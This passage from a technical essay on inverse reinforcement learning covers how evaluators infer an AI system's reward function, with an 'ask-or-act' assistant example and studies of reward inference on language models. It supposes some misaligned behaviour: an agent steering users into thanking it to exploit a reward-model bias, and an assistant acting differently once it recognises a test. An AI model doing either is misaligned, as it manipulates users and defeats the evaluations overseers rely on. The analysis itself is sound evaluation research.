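No other soft value is possible if the discount factor γ is below 1. Suppose the largest soft value in any state were a positive number M. The next state's value could add at most γM to the present state's soft value, so M would have to be at most γM, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out a negative minimum.

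The transition probabilities enter these equations only through γE[V(S′)], which is zero. The log-policy reward therefore predicts the same policy under any transition probabilities and any discount factor below 1, provided λ stays the same. It represents habits that do not respond to consequences.

A small adjustment to the reward gives the same result for the Boltzmann-rational model, which uses ordinary optimal values. If we subtract λ times the logarithm of the most likely action's probability in each state, the highest reward in that state becomes zero. The optimal value is then zero in every state, so the model's choice probabilities match the original policy.

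Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result. An observer can choose any function v of the state, and exactly one reward function that depends only on state and action will produce the observed policy with v as its soft value:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

The added terms are potential shaping, averaged over the next state. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk numbers. The policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, as in potential shaping. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the class of reward functions similarly and uses a least-squares rule to select one member.

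van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the log-policy reward as a "pseudo-reward". They show that it gives the correct difference in expected return between any two policies, even if the agent really has another reward function in the class. But they warn that this holds only for the original transition probabilities and discount factor.

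Some common methods come close to assuming the habit reading. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods treat the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This in effect assumes the agent is short-sighted, because it ignores differences in what happens later. An evaluator who uses such a method may mistake a description of the agent's choice probabilities for a goal.

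### Habit and goal when harm becomes more likely

In the ask-or-act example, λ is 1/5 = 0.2. The log-policy reward is 0.2 × log 0.731 = −0.063 for asking and 0.2 × log 0.269 = −0.263 for acting. Adding 1.063 to both sets the reward for asking to 1, as before, and the reward for acting to 0.8, whether acting ends well or in harm. The resulting pair, (0.8, 0.8), was already in the equivalence class.

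The assistant may therefore be following a habit, pursuing the intended rewards (2, −10) or pursuing the rival rewards (0, 8). All three explanations fit the original data equally well. The table shows how often the assistant would ask under each explanation, and the regret if acting leads to harm half the time.

| Explanation | Asks when harm is 5% likely | Asks when harm is 10% likely | Asks when harm is 50% likely | Regret at 50% |
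|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.34 |
| Intended rewards (2, −10) | 11.9% | 73.1% | Almost always | Almost 0 |
| Rival rewards (0, 8) | 95.3% | 73.1% | Almost never | Almost 5 |

At 50%, an assistant with the intended rewards would act about once in 70 billion decisions, and one with the rival rewards would ask about three times in 10 million. The habitual assistant does not react to the change, so its regret is the 1.34 calculated earlier for such a system.

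An evaluator can therefore learn a lot from a short test in the changed environment. A single decision to act is very strong evidence against the intended rewards, as is a single request for instructions against the rival rewards. A system with the habit would also ask for instructions often, but it would do so 15 times in a row less than 1% of the time.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a formal version of this comparison. It describes a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a small grid world. In the ask-or-act example, suppose an evaluator starts by giving the three explanations equal probability. After ten requests in a row at the new level of danger,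 the intended rewards have a probability of about 96% and the habit about 4%.

If the assistant keeps asking 73.1% of the time, it is misaligned in the new environment, although it has no bad goal. About 134 in a thousand decisions now end in harm, compared with 27 before. An evaluator who looked only for a reward function that favoured harm would miss this misalignment. The same habit is too cautious when harm is only 5% likely, because acting is then better by 0.4, and the habit's regret is 0.29.

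Normalised regret can hide the deterioration. In a choice between two actions, it equals the probability of taking the worse one, so the habit's normalised regret is 0.269 whether harm is 10% or 50% likely. To compare the two environments, an evaluator should divide both regrets by the same range.

Cao and colleagues connect the need to find an agent's true reward function with a criticism that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when regulation changes, so a rule estimated under old regulations predicts behaviour poorly under new ones. His argument assumes that people optimise. If they act out of habit instead, the old rule is still the right one for predicting what they will do.

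A test in one new environment rules out only habits that ignore the change. If the assistant can see how dangerous acting is, the danger is part of the state, and training could have given it a separate habit for each level. It might ask 73.1% of the time when the danger is 10% and almost always when it is 50%. This longer list of habits has its own log-policy reward and would pass the test as well as the intended rewards. An evaluator would learn more by testing the assistant at a level of danger it had never encountered, because training could not have given it a specific habit for that level.

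### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Even if a system does pursue a reward, the evaluator's model of how it chooses will contain some errors. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the model of a perfect optimiser is not robust to any such errors, even if the evaluator only wants to know which policies are optimal for the system. The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust.

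Suppose an evaluator wrongly assumes that the noisy assistant takes only optimal actions. The assistant sometimes asks and sometimes acts, so the evaluator would have to conclude that it values the two equally. Acting would then have to be worth 1, which rules out the intended reward function even if the assistant has it. Always acting would also count as optimal, so the optimal-policy definition would wrongly classify the assistant as misaligned.

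The evaluator can misjudge how reliable the system is and still predict its behaviour correctly. If the evaluator assumes that β is 10 when it is 5, the inferred difference between asking and acting is 0.1 instead of 0.2. The intended reward function still fits if all its differences are halved, which gives 1 for asking, 1.5 for the good ending and −4.5 for harm. Halving the differences cancels out doubling β, so the predictions are also correct in a new environment.

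Errors about the environment are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that however small an evaluator's error in the discount factor or transition probabilities, there are cases in which the inferred reward function is at least about 0.5 from the true one on the STARC scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate call this a very large distance. In 2023 they had expected that if these values were almost right, the inferred ranking of policies would be almost right too. Mistaking an 11% chance of harm for 10%, which excluded the intended pair in the earlier example, is an error about the environment.

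Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed policy, which any finite sample will contain. Suppose that one assistant values asking 0.01 above acting and another values it 0.01 below. With β = 5, the first asks about 51% of the time and the second about 49%. An observer could easily confuse the two, even though their reward functions rank all policies in opposite orders. They prove that every behavioural model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness.

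The proof concerns the worst case, and an evaluator can often tell whether that case applies. If an assistant asks 73.1% of the time, the estimate of that rate would have to be off by more than 23 percentage points to reverse the ranking of asking and acting. Confusing the two nearly indifferent assistants would also do little harm in absolute terms, since the wrong action loses only 0.01.

### Agents that change their minds

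The usual models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces the weight of a reward by the same proportion. Research suggests that people and other animals discount hyperbolically, giving a reward at time t a weight such as 1/(1 + t). The difference matters to an evaluator who infers the intended reward function from people's behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0. From the start, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth

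−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is the next step and counts in full. The rest of the plan is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

The same rewards can lead to three different policies:

- A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership without foreseeing its change of mind, then goes home.
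- A sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind and goes home without buying anything.

The naive agent paid for a membership it never used. If going home is worth 0 in both places, an evaluator who assumed the agent was a perfect optimiser with exponential discounting would have to infer that buying the membership had a reward of at least 0. The evaluator would conclude that the agent did not mind the cost, or even that it liked owning memberships.

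The ambiguity remains even when the evaluator knows exactly how the agent discounts. Skalse and Abate studied noisy versions of all three agents and proved that, in nearly every environment where runs must end, reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well can have different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This result holds unless the agent's discounting and exponential discounting give the same relative weight to a reward one step away. An evaluator therefore could not reliably work out what a person would want after correcting for their impatience, even from unlimited observations.

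Skalse and Abate also point out that no realistic behavioural model will be completely free of error. Calculating regret from an observed policy avoids relying on such a model of the system, but it still depends on the intended reward function. If the evaluator used the wrong behavioural model to infer that function from people, the regret will be wrong too.

### Whether to exclude rewards that restate behaviour

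A sceptic might refuse to count the log-policy reward as a reward function. Every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability has one, so we learn nothing about a system from knowing that it has one. It also doesn't make behaviour simpler to predict. In CoinRun, a reward of 10 for reaching the coin lets us predict what a competent player will do in thousands of levels, while a log-policy reward needs a separate number for every action in every state.

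This criticism is fair if the aim is to explain the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a similar view, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An observer can ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. Under the proposed measure, a policy that does as badly as possible by some standard is no less goal-directed than one that does as well as possible, because neither result is likely to be an accident. The measure therefore identifies behaviour organised around harm without assuming that the system seeks harm.

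However, even if an evaluator excludes rewards that restate behaviour, the assistant could still be following a habit. Suppose the evaluator excludes (0.8, 0.8), leaving only the intended and rival rewards, and further evidence then eliminates the rival. The remaining reward predicts almost no regret when harm is 50% likely, so the evaluator would call the assistant aligned. If the assistant was following a habit, its regret would be 1.34, and the verdict would be wrong even though every remaining reward function supported it.

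The evaluator can avoid this error by keeping "no goal" as a separate hypothesis, which predicts that the system will continue its old policy. Under that hypothesis, definitions that refer to the system's reward function classify the system as neither aligned nor misaligned, but the regret definition still classifies it as one or the other.

Deciding which reward functions to exclude is also hard. The pair (0.8, 0.8) restates a habit, but it could equally describe a real goal. A contractor who gets the same fee whether a job succeeds or fails has rewards of this form. In the ask-or-act example, the habit and the goal predict the same choices at every probability of harm, so no test that varies this probability can distinguish them. An evaluator can still calculate the regret at any of those probabilities without distinguishing them.

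Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether an observer can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property that researchers can measure, and that tests for it show only how well a formal model fits a system. But even on this view, some models fit better than others. If the assistant keeps asking 73.1% of the time when harm is 50% likely, the model with the intended rewards fits badly.

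## Narrowing the class with further evidence

When equivalent reward functions lead to different verdicts, an evaluator can look for evidence that distinguishes them by watching the system in more environments, combining different kinds of data or building environments for the purpose. These methods take time and require access to the system. Ruling out some reward functions by assumption is easier, but the verdict then depends on the assumption being correct.

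### A second environment

In the ask-or-act example, the noisy assistant's choices at a 10% probability of harm left every pair on the line 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8. Suppose the evaluator also observes the assistant where acting leads to harm half the time, and learns its exact choice probabilities there. With the intended rewards, acting is now worth −4, which gives a second equation:

0.5x + 0.5y = −4.

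The two lines cross only at x = 2 and y = −10. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same constant could be added to all three rewards, and fixing the reward for asking at 1 removes it.

In practice, the evaluator could not measure the second probability, because the assistant would almost never act. After seeing it ask a thousand times in a row, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it acts less than 0.3% of the time, so acting is worth less than about −0.16. On the original line, this leaves the pairs with x above 1.04 and y below −1.36, which excludes (0, 8) and (0.8, 0.8) but does not identify the rewards.

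A milder change works better. If harm is 5% likely, the assistant asks 11.9% of the time, so acting is worth 1.4. The new line, 0.95x + 0.05y = 1.4, also crosses the first at (2, −10). But the change can be too mild. If acting is worth a₁ when the probability of harm is p₁, and a₂ when it is p₂, then

x − y = (a₁ − a₂) / (p₂ − p₁),

so a small difference between the probabilities magnifies any error in the estimated values. With a thousand decisions in each environment, the standard error of x − y, whose true value is 12, is about 0.5 for probabilities of 5% and 10%. For 10% and 11%, it is about 2.2.

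Two such equations always have a solution, so solving them cannot show that the behavioural model is wrong. For example, an assistant that asked 73.1% of the time from habit would still yield rewards of (0.8, 0.8). A third environment can test the model. With rewards of (2, −10), the model predicts that the assistant will ask 90% of the time when harm is 12% likely, so a clearly different rate would be evidence against it.

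### Seeing only the preferred action

A perfect optimiser reveals only which action it prefers. If it asks at both 10% and 50%, the evaluator learns that

0.9x + 0.1y < 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y < 1.

These inequalities exclude (0, 8) but not (−10, 10), under which the assistant would start to act once harm was more than 55% likely. Repeating the test at a higher level of danger has not shown that the assistant dislikes harm.

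A safer environment is more informative. Suppose the assistant acts when the probability of harm is 5% and asks when it is 10%. The value of acting changes linearly with that probability, and it has fallen from above 1, the value of asking, to below 1. The good ending must therefore be worth more than 1 and harm less than 1. Many pairs of values still fit, but all of them rank harm below the good ending.

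The evaluator can also search for the probability at which the assistant switches, halving the interval with each test. Seven tests locate it to within one percentage point. With the intended rewards, it is 1/12, or about 8.3%. Knowing the exact probability would leave only the scale of the rewards unknown, as with choices between lotteries.

### How many environments are enough

Amin and Singh extend this search to any finite number of states. They assume that the agent is a perfect optimiser, that its reward depends only on the state it arrives in, and that the experimenter can set any transition probabilities and see the agent's whole policy.

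The method first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. The experimenter puts the states in pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Each round halves the number of candidates. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds of all the gambles at once to find where each state lies between the two extremes.

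If the rewards are rescaled so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1, this procedure finds every reward to within ε. The number of environments it needs grows in proportion to log(d/ε), and about 27 are enough for a thousand states and an error of 0.01. The guarantee excludes an agent with the same reward in every state.

Few experimenters have this much control. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate reward functions. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. When they used a single maze, even the best of the many settings they tried misjudged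 some square's reward by more than 5.

For a noisy agent whose taste for randomness is known, Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough. They let the reward depend on the state and the action. Any two reward functions that fit the policy in the first environment differ by v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(S′)] for some function v of the state. In the second environment, they differ by w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(S′)] for some function w. To fit both policies, they must differ in both ways at once:

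v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(S′)] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(S′)] for every s and a.

This equation always has solutions in which v and w are both constant. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if every solution has a constant v or a constant w. In that case, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. With n states and k actions, there are nk equations in 2n unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have varied enough effects.

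Finding that no reward function fits the evidence is also useful, because it can reveal a false assumption. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the assistant's reward for acting doesn't depend on the ending. The choices at 5% imply a reward of 1.4 and those at 10% imply 0.8, so the assumption must be wrong.

Changing only the discount factor can also be enough. In the earlier waiting example, an agent could take 5 now or wait for two rewards, r₁ and r₂. If its noisy choices show that waiting is worth 5.4 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 4.8 at 0.8, then

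r₁ + 0.9r₂ = 5.4 and r₁ + 0.8r₂ = 4.8,

so r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 6. An evaluator can't directly set how much a system values the future, but could end runs at random. An 11% chance of stopping after each step lowers an effective discount factor of 0.9 to 0.8.

A deadline can replace a second environment, because the agent faces the same rewards with fewer and fewer steps left. Cao and colleagues prove that observing how the policy changes as the deadline approaches can identify a reward function that stays the same over time, again up to a constant. For this to work, the evaluator must know the reward for the final state, and the agent must be able to reach every state and vary how long it spends in each.

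Rolland and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), restate the two-environment condition as a test of the rank of a matrix. They extend it to rewards built from known features and to transition probabilities known only approximately. They also ask when evidence from two environments is enough to find the best policy in a third, which is sometimes possible even if the reward function remains ambiguous.

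These results assume that the evaluator knows each policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the same conditions do not guarantee transfer when the evaluator has only a finite set of demonstrations. In the ask-or-act example, exact probabilities of 10% and 11% would identify the rewards, but estimating them from a thousand decisions in each environment leaves a large error. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, and show that a large enough difference guarantees transfer.

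### Choosing which environments to use

An additional environment helps only if it provides new information. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, make this precise for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For any two possible runs in an environment, they take the difference between the runs' discounted feature totals. The environment's span is the set of all linear combinations of these differences. They prove that if a second environment adds a direction to the first one's span, then some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but not all feedback from both.

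The proof takes a direction u that is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to every difference in the second. Adding a multiple of u to the true weights changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough multiple with the right sign reverses a comparison in the second.

In the ask-or-act example, suppose that acting could also destroy the user's data, with a reward of z, but that this never happens in the tests. The tests might identify x and y exactly without constraining z at all. Further tests without data loss would not help, and an assistant that valued destroying data would pass them all.

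Larian and colleagues used the idea to teach reward functions to a learner. Their algorithm first selects environments that together reveal as many constraints as possible, then selects feedback within them. They tested it on 6 × 6 grids and on mazes with lava. For each domain, they generated 50 environments with the same true reward function, held out 10 for evaluation, and repeated the procedure ten times.

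The learned reward functions led to zero regret in the held-out grids and almost none in the held-out lava mazes. A baseline that used the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse throughout. The table shows the average number of environments each method used.

| Feedback | Grids: selected | Grids: random | Lava mazes: selected | Lava mazes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
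| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The random baseline used slightly more environments and still learned less, so the number of environments matters less than what they reveal. However, the baseline's environments and feedback were both random, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each. An evaluator would also find selection harder, because the teacher in these experiments already knew the true reward function, which an evaluator is trying to discover.

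### Combining kinds of data

Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources can separate some reward functions that the other cannot, the two together are strictly less ambiguous than either alone. This is because only the reward functions that fit both sources remain.

Suppose the evaluator knows the noisy assistant's policy at a 10% probability of harm, and also learns that the assistant prefers a certain good ending to asking. The policy restricts the reward pairs (x, y) to the line y = 8 − 9x, and the preference restricts them to x > 1. Harm is then worth less than −1 in every remaining pair, so adding this one comparison is enough to show that asking is the better action whenever harm is at least 10% likely. In safer environments, the better action still depends on the pair. At a 5% probability of harm, acting is better under (2, −10), but asking is better under (1.1, −1.9).

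Skalse and colleagues warn that, within a fixed environment, most data sources seem to leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest combining data from several environments. The comparison in the example already does this, because the evaluator must offer the assistant a guaranteed good ending, which the original environment does not contain. Asking the assistant what it prefers would be easier, but would show only what it reports.

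The best kind of feedback also depends on how much the evaluator can collect. Larian and colleagues found that with five pieces of feedback in one grid, demonstrations left the smallest set of reward functions and emergency stops left the largest. A demonstration shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative in each state visited, while each piece of the other kinds of feedback gives one inequality. With unlimited noiseless feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can rank any two runs, including two bad ones.

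### Two tests for an infinite family of environments

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a system is aligned needs much less evidence. Brown and colleagues prove that two tests can verify a perfect optimiser's alignment across an infinite family of environments. These environments share the same states and intended reward function, which depends only on the state, but may differ in their actions, transition probabilities, starting states and discount factors.

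The ask-or-act example includes a small version of the test. The designers want the assistant to act if harm is less than 8.3% likely and to ask if it is more likely. The evaluator tests one probability on each side, 7.5% and 9.1%. An assistant that acts at 7.5% and asks at 9.1% must switch somewhere between them, so it makes the intended choice at every probability outside that interval. Inside the interval, a wrong choice loses at most 0.1, so the two decisions are enough to verify that the assistant's regret is at most 0.1 at every probability of harm.

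The general test does this for all states at once. First rescale the intended rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In every other state s, the robot can stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. The tester builds two environments, with

α = R(s) − δ in the first and α = R(s) + δ in the second,

keeping α between 0 and 1. An aligned robot should stay in every state of the first environment and gamble in every state of the second. If it does both, its own rescaled reward R′ satisfies

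R(s) − δ ≤ R′(s) ≤ R(s) + δ for every state s.

Brown and colleagues also prove that if the two reward functions differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, the robot's regret is at most ε in every environment in the family. Setting δ to this value completes the argument.

The result has several limitations. Each of the two queries asks for a complete policy, so with a thousand states the tester has to learn two thousand choices. The margin δ also shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. For a tolerance of 0.1, it is 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.0005 at 0.99, so the tester must fix the highest discount factor in advance. The proof shows only that passing is sufficient, so a robot that fails may still be within the tolerance. The proof also divides by the range of the robot's rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that values every state equally, and such a robot could pass by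 luck.

### Why this does not contradict the transfer theorems

The theorems on changed environments showed that evidence from one environment cannot guarantee the right behaviour if that environment changes even slightly. The two results rest on different assumptions.

| | Transfer theorems | Two-test theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One environment, fixed in advance | Two environments that the tester builds |
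| System's reward | Can depend on the action and the next state | Depends only on the state |
| Agent | Perfect or noisy optimiser | Perfect optimiser |
| States | The same after the change | The same in every environment |
| Aim | A reward function that is right after the change | A verdict against a known intended reward function |

The tester needs to be free to change the environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent walks to square x. Even though its reward depends only on the state, observing it in one grid cannot show whether it also values square y.

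The restriction on rewards is just as important, because if the reward could also depend on the action, a system might dislike harm caused by the tester's gamble but like the same harm when caused by an action available in deployment. The tester could then learn nothing about the deployed action from the system's choices in the tests.

A noisy agent would sometimes choose wrongly even with exactly the intended rewards, so the tester would have to estimate choice probabilities instead of checking single answers. If deployment included a state missing from the tests, such as the loss of the user's data, the guarantee would not cover it.

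Brown and colleagues suggest a more modest method for cases where the evaluator can list the later environments in advance. If a robot's reward weights pass their single-environment test for every environment on the list, the robot is aligned in all of them.

### Restricting which reward functions count

An evaluator can also shrink the class without collecting more data. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the assistant values the good ending at 2, as the designers do. The original evidence, 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.8, then gives y = −10, and the evaluator concludes that the assistant has the intended rewards.

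But if the assistant's rewards are really (0, 8), the evaluator reaches the same conclusion, and the data fit it perfectly. More observations in the same environment would make the estimate more precise without revealing the error. Testing in a second environment showed that the earlier assumption, that acting had one fixed reward, was false. It would also show that this assumption is false, but an evaluator who believed the rewards were already known might see no reason to run the test.

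A common restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to identify the ambiguity that remains under this assumption. They study the curvature of the function that measures how badly each set of weights fits the demonstrations, which may be flat in some directions. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a flat direction. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so the evaluator can find them before observing the system.

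If the features in the ask-or-act example are asking, the good ending and harm, one environment leaves two independent flat directions. The first adds 1 to all three rewards. The second adds 1 to the reward for the good ending and subtracts 9 from the reward for harm. Adding a second environment with a different probability of harm removes the second direction. This calculation does not reveal whether a feature, such as data loss, is missing from the list.

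A further assumption is that the system knows the environment's transition probabilities. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) studies how much an observer can learn about those probabilities from seeing the optimal actions for every reward function of a given form. If rewards can depend on the next state, the actions determine the probabilities in every state that offers a choice, but if rewards depend only on the state and the action, many sets of probabilities produce the same optimal actions. An evaluator usually sees a system pursue only one reward function, which gives much less information, so it may be impossible to separate the system's beliefs from its rewards.

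### Identifying the reward and settling the verdict

Some evidence is too dangerous to collect. An evaluator cannot let an assistant destroy real data to find out whether it values doing so, and must simulate the loss instead. The test is informative only if the assistant values the simulated loss as it would a real one, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Treating simulated and real losses as the same state is another assumption that no safe experiment can fully check.

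An evaluator who can run tests should first decide what the tests need to establish. Amin and Singh's procedure finds the whole reward function, and it needs more environments as the number of states or the required precision grows. Brown and colleagues' test needs two environments however many states there are, because it only compares the system's reward function with one the tester already knows. In the ask-or-act example, a perfect optimiser that acted at 5% and asked at 10% must have ranked harm below the good ending, even though infinitely many reward functions still fitted its behaviour.

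Identifying the reward function may also not be enough to judge whether a system is aligned. Even with exactly the intended rewards, the noisy assistant makes too many mistakes to meet a regret tolerance of 0.05.

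## Applying the procedure to language models

An evaluator can apply the procedure to a language model by treating each prompt as a state and each reply as an action. Developers often train these models on preferences. People or programs compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developers train a separate reward model to score the preferred reply higher. They then train the language model to write replies that score well.

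### What comparisons of replies leave open

Let r(x, y) be the reward for reply y to prompt x. In the usual model of noisy comparison, the logarithm of the odds of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt changes the rewards for both replies by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. Comparisons of replies to one prompt therefore cannot determine f(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) presents this result and shows that f(x) does not affect the result of the usual training method either.

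That method rewards the model for high-scoring replies and penalises it for moving away from its original policy, π₀. The best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), which cancels. If the conversation ends after one reply, this is a case of potential shaping, in which the prompt has a potential of −f(x) and the end has a potential of zero.

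The term can matter if a reply affects which prompt comes next. Suppose an agent can give reply A, with a reward of 1.0, or reply B, with a reward of 0.8. Each leads to a different prompt, and the agent's reply to that prompt earns 1. Without discounting, A leads to a total of 2.0 and B to 1.8. Now suppose that a hidden term adds 0.5 to the reward for any reply to the prompt that follows B. The totals become

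1.0 + 1 = 2.0 for A and 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 for B.

An agent that maximises its total reward now chooses B, although every comparison of replies to a single prompt comes out as before.

Potential shaping would have preserved the agent's choice by also subtracting 0.5 from the reward for B, since B leads to the affected prompt. B would then earn 0.3 at first and 1.8 in total. But comparisons of single replies rule out this version, even though they allow the change that reverses the choice. People would prefer A to B 55% of the time if the rewards were 1.0 and 0.8, and 67% of the time if they were 1.0 and 0.3.

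A reward model might give slightly higher scores to all replies to users who have just said thank you. Nobody comparing two replies to such a user would notice, because both replies get the same bonus. But an agent trained to maximise total reward over a conversation could score higher by steering users towards thanking it, even if its answers were worse.

Comparing whole conversations would reveal the hidden term. If two conversations start from the same prompt, people would prefer the one containing reply B 45% of the time if the term is absent and 57% of the time if it is present. An evaluator who has seen only single replies can still reach an invariant verdict about single replies, but not about an agent that chooses replies for their later effects.

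### Inferring the objectives of trained models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, a team at Imperial College London tested reward inference on language models whose training reward they knew. They trained seven models, with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to supply the reward. For each prompt, they paired a short reply from the trained model with one from the same model before training, and treated the trained model's reply as preferred.

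The formula for the best policy explains why such pairs contain information about the reward. Rearranging it gives

log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y)/λ − log Z(x).

An observer who has to guess which of two replies to a prompt came from the trained model and which from the original does best by comparing their log ratios, where each ratio is the reply's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the original. A score that separates the two models' replies as well as possible therefore recovers the training reward, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the prompt, if training reached its optimum. The same calculation would produce a "reward" for a model that had only picked up new habits, much as the log-policy reward does.

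The team assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the model computes from the reply alone. This assumption rules out reward terms that depend only on the prompt, without any evidence against them. It also gives the answer "yes" the same reward whatever the question was.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights, instead of choosing one set. They split the data into five rounds and started each round from the previous round's distribution. To measure how far the distribution narrowed, they used the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The table compares one round with five for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

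| Measure | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the trained model's reply scored higher | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about single texts that comes from uncertainty about the reward | 0.127 | 0.068 |

The log-determinant fell by 701, an enormous reduction in volume, but one spread over many weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation of text, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%.

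The measure may also overstate the narrowing, because the method treats the weights as independent. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, as the coin and the right-hand end did in CoinRun. The data can then determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, its correct variance after unlimited data is still 0.5, but the approximation's variance falls towards zero, as if the data had resolved the ambiguity.

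Dividing the data into rounds cannot by itself narrow the class of reward functions that explain the behaviour. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the data are used all at once or in rounds, so any extra narrowing comes from additional data or from the approximation.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the later estimates were more useful. The researchers retrained the original model using the average inferred reward function. With the estimate from one round of inference, the model gave incoherent replies such as "Edit. And", which contained no toxic words. With estimates from two or more rounds, the replies were coherent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. The single-round estimate had predicted the comparisons just as accurately, so accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to how a model would behave after training on the estimate.

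The distribution can also show where the remaining candidates differ. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected replies from others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier alone scored 0.55 to 0.58. But in a model of this form, the variance grows almost automatically as a text's features move away from those in the training data. A high variance therefore indicates that a text is unlike the training data, but not necessarily that the candidates differ in a way that matters for alignment.

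In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) focused on the pairs of replies that an inferred reward function ranked wrongly or scored almost equally. They added a second component to the reward function and trained it on these "failures", requiring the preferred reply to score higher by a larger margin. They tested the method on four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs of replies for each.

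The stricter margin provably shrinks the set of reward functions that fit. But if a reward function already satisfies the ordinary margin on every pair, multiplying all its rewards by a large enough number makes it satisfy the stricter one too. The stricter margin then excludes only versions with small rewards, and every ranking of replies that was possible before remains possible. It can matter more when no function fits every pair, because it then changes which errors count most.

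The results for Pythia-410M show that higher accuracy does not always mean greater closeness to the true reward. The first column of figures gives the score for separating toxic from non-toxic text, where 0.5 is again chance. The second gives a version of the STARC distance from the true reward, which here runs from 0 to 2.

| Method (maximum-entropy version) | Separating toxic text | Distance from the true reward |
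|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

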